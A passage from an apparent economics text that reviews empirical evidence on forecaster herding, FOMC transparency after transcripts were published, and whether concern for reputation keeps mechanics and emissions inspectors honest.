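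In *Who Herds?* (2006), Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati devised a test that does not require seeing the analyst's signal. An honest forecast should be as likely to prove too high as too low, given what the analyst knew, whether it is above or below the consensus. If the consensus is 2 and a forecaster whose best estimate is 4 says "3" to stay near it, growth will turn out higher than her forecast 76 per cent of the time. If she says "5" to stand out, growth will turn out lower than her forecast equally often. A researcher with many forecasts can therefore detect either habit by comparing them with the outcomes.

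The study found that analysts *anti-herd*, meaning that they exaggerated their differences from one another. Forecasts above the consensus tended to be too high and those below it too low. The test allows for information that analysts share and for shocks that affect a whole industry, either of which could look like herding in a simpler comparison.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since juniors could exaggerate less than seniors while both groups still exaggerate. But anti-herding is the opposite of what Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster wants to do when listeners take her at her word. It fits a contest better, because an analyst trying to win a prize for the best forecast gains from standing out. It could also arise if analysts know how able they are and want to appear confident, or if they trust their own information too much. For these forecasters, the evidence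 supports neither the predicted direction nor the mechanism, although Hong and colleagues' results do support a link between career worries and caution.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, in which advisers convey only rough messages such as "above" or "below", is harder to reject because a precise forecast might be a conventional way of sending a rough message. Its exact value would then mean little, but the test in *Who Herds?* relies on taking the numbers literally.

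### Did publishing transcripts change a committee?

In most fields, nobody records what advisers say when they think outsiders will never hear it. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is an exception. Its staff taped meetings to prepare the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 it emerged that the Federal Reserve had kept written transcripts. It began publishing them with a five-year delay, so researchers can compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read their words.

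Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) made this comparison in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, using software to classify the topics and language of each speech. Because the economy and the committee's work also changed over these years, a simple before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence, so they looked at whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. Newer members have less of a record, so what they say should affect their reputation more.

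With openness, newer members used more facts and figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. This is the discipline that people hope openness will bring. When the committee turned to the interest-rate decision, newer members took less part in the debate and kept closer to the chairman, Alan Greenspan, as Prat's earlier model of conformity predicts. A measure of how much members' language influenced later discussion suggested that the benefit was larger than the harm.

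This evidence supports the direction of both predictions. The mechanism is less certain, because the transcripts record speeches, not the private views behind them. A new member who agreed with Greenspan after 1993 may have been hiding a doubt, or better preparation may have led her to the same conclusion. A member's influence on the discussion also does not prove that her advice was right.

### Do honest mechanics lose their customers?

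In Ely and Välimäki's model, a mechanic does a useless tune-up to prove that she isn't the kind who always replaces engines, and customers who foresee this stay away. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) studied a laboratory game in which reputation could help or harm a long-run player. They varied whether the people who dealt with her could see her past choices. Reputation seldom did harm, and it helped less than theory predicts. When protecting her reputation conflicted with her concern for other people, she usually acted on that concern.

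That concern could be enough to keep the mechanic honest if she isn't too patient. In the earlier example, she gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. Suppose she also loses an extra c when she knowingly does a useless repair. When one more new engine would end her business, she will still replace an engine that needs it if c is at least δ/(1 − δ) − 3. At δ = 0.8 an extra loss of 1 is enough, but at δ = 0.95 it has to be 16. Ordinary decency can therefore prevent the collapse in a short laboratory game even if the theorem about extremely patient mechanics is correct. The evidence does not support the bad reputation effect as a description of how people usually behave.

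Outside the laboratory, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Thomas Hubbard, 2002) examines vehicle emissions inspections in California, where private garages decide whether a car passes. Drivers were about 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Their choice of garage also depended on how often it failed other people's cars. A garage therefore loses business when it fails a car, even if the car should have failed.

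This resembles the mechanic's problem, but the market for inspections doesn't collapse, because the law requires drivers to have their cars tested. Drivers also want to pass, so a garage with a reputation for leniency serves them well, at the expense of everyone who breathes the air. Hubbard's results show that customers judge experts by their verdicts, but not that experts harm their own customers to look honest.

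Car repair is closer to the model because the customer wants an accurate diagnosis. For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Henry Schneider (2012) took a car with known defects to garages undercover. At some he seemed likely to come back, and at others he said he was about to move away. If concern for reputation keeps mechanics honest, they should treat a possible regular customer better. If they want to prove that they don't overcharge, they should recommend less work to him.

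Schneider's visits to garages provided no support for the mechanism of bad reputation, and little for the more hopeful idea that repeat business keeps mechanics honest. Garages often recommended unnecessary work and often missed real faults, and the prospect of future business made little difference to the repairs they proposed. Carelessness explains the missed faults more simply than the concern for reputation that leads to useless tune-ups in the model, particularly as garages also often missed faults when the customer was leaving town. If drivers can't judge a repair even afterwards, they have little on which to base a mechanic's reputation.
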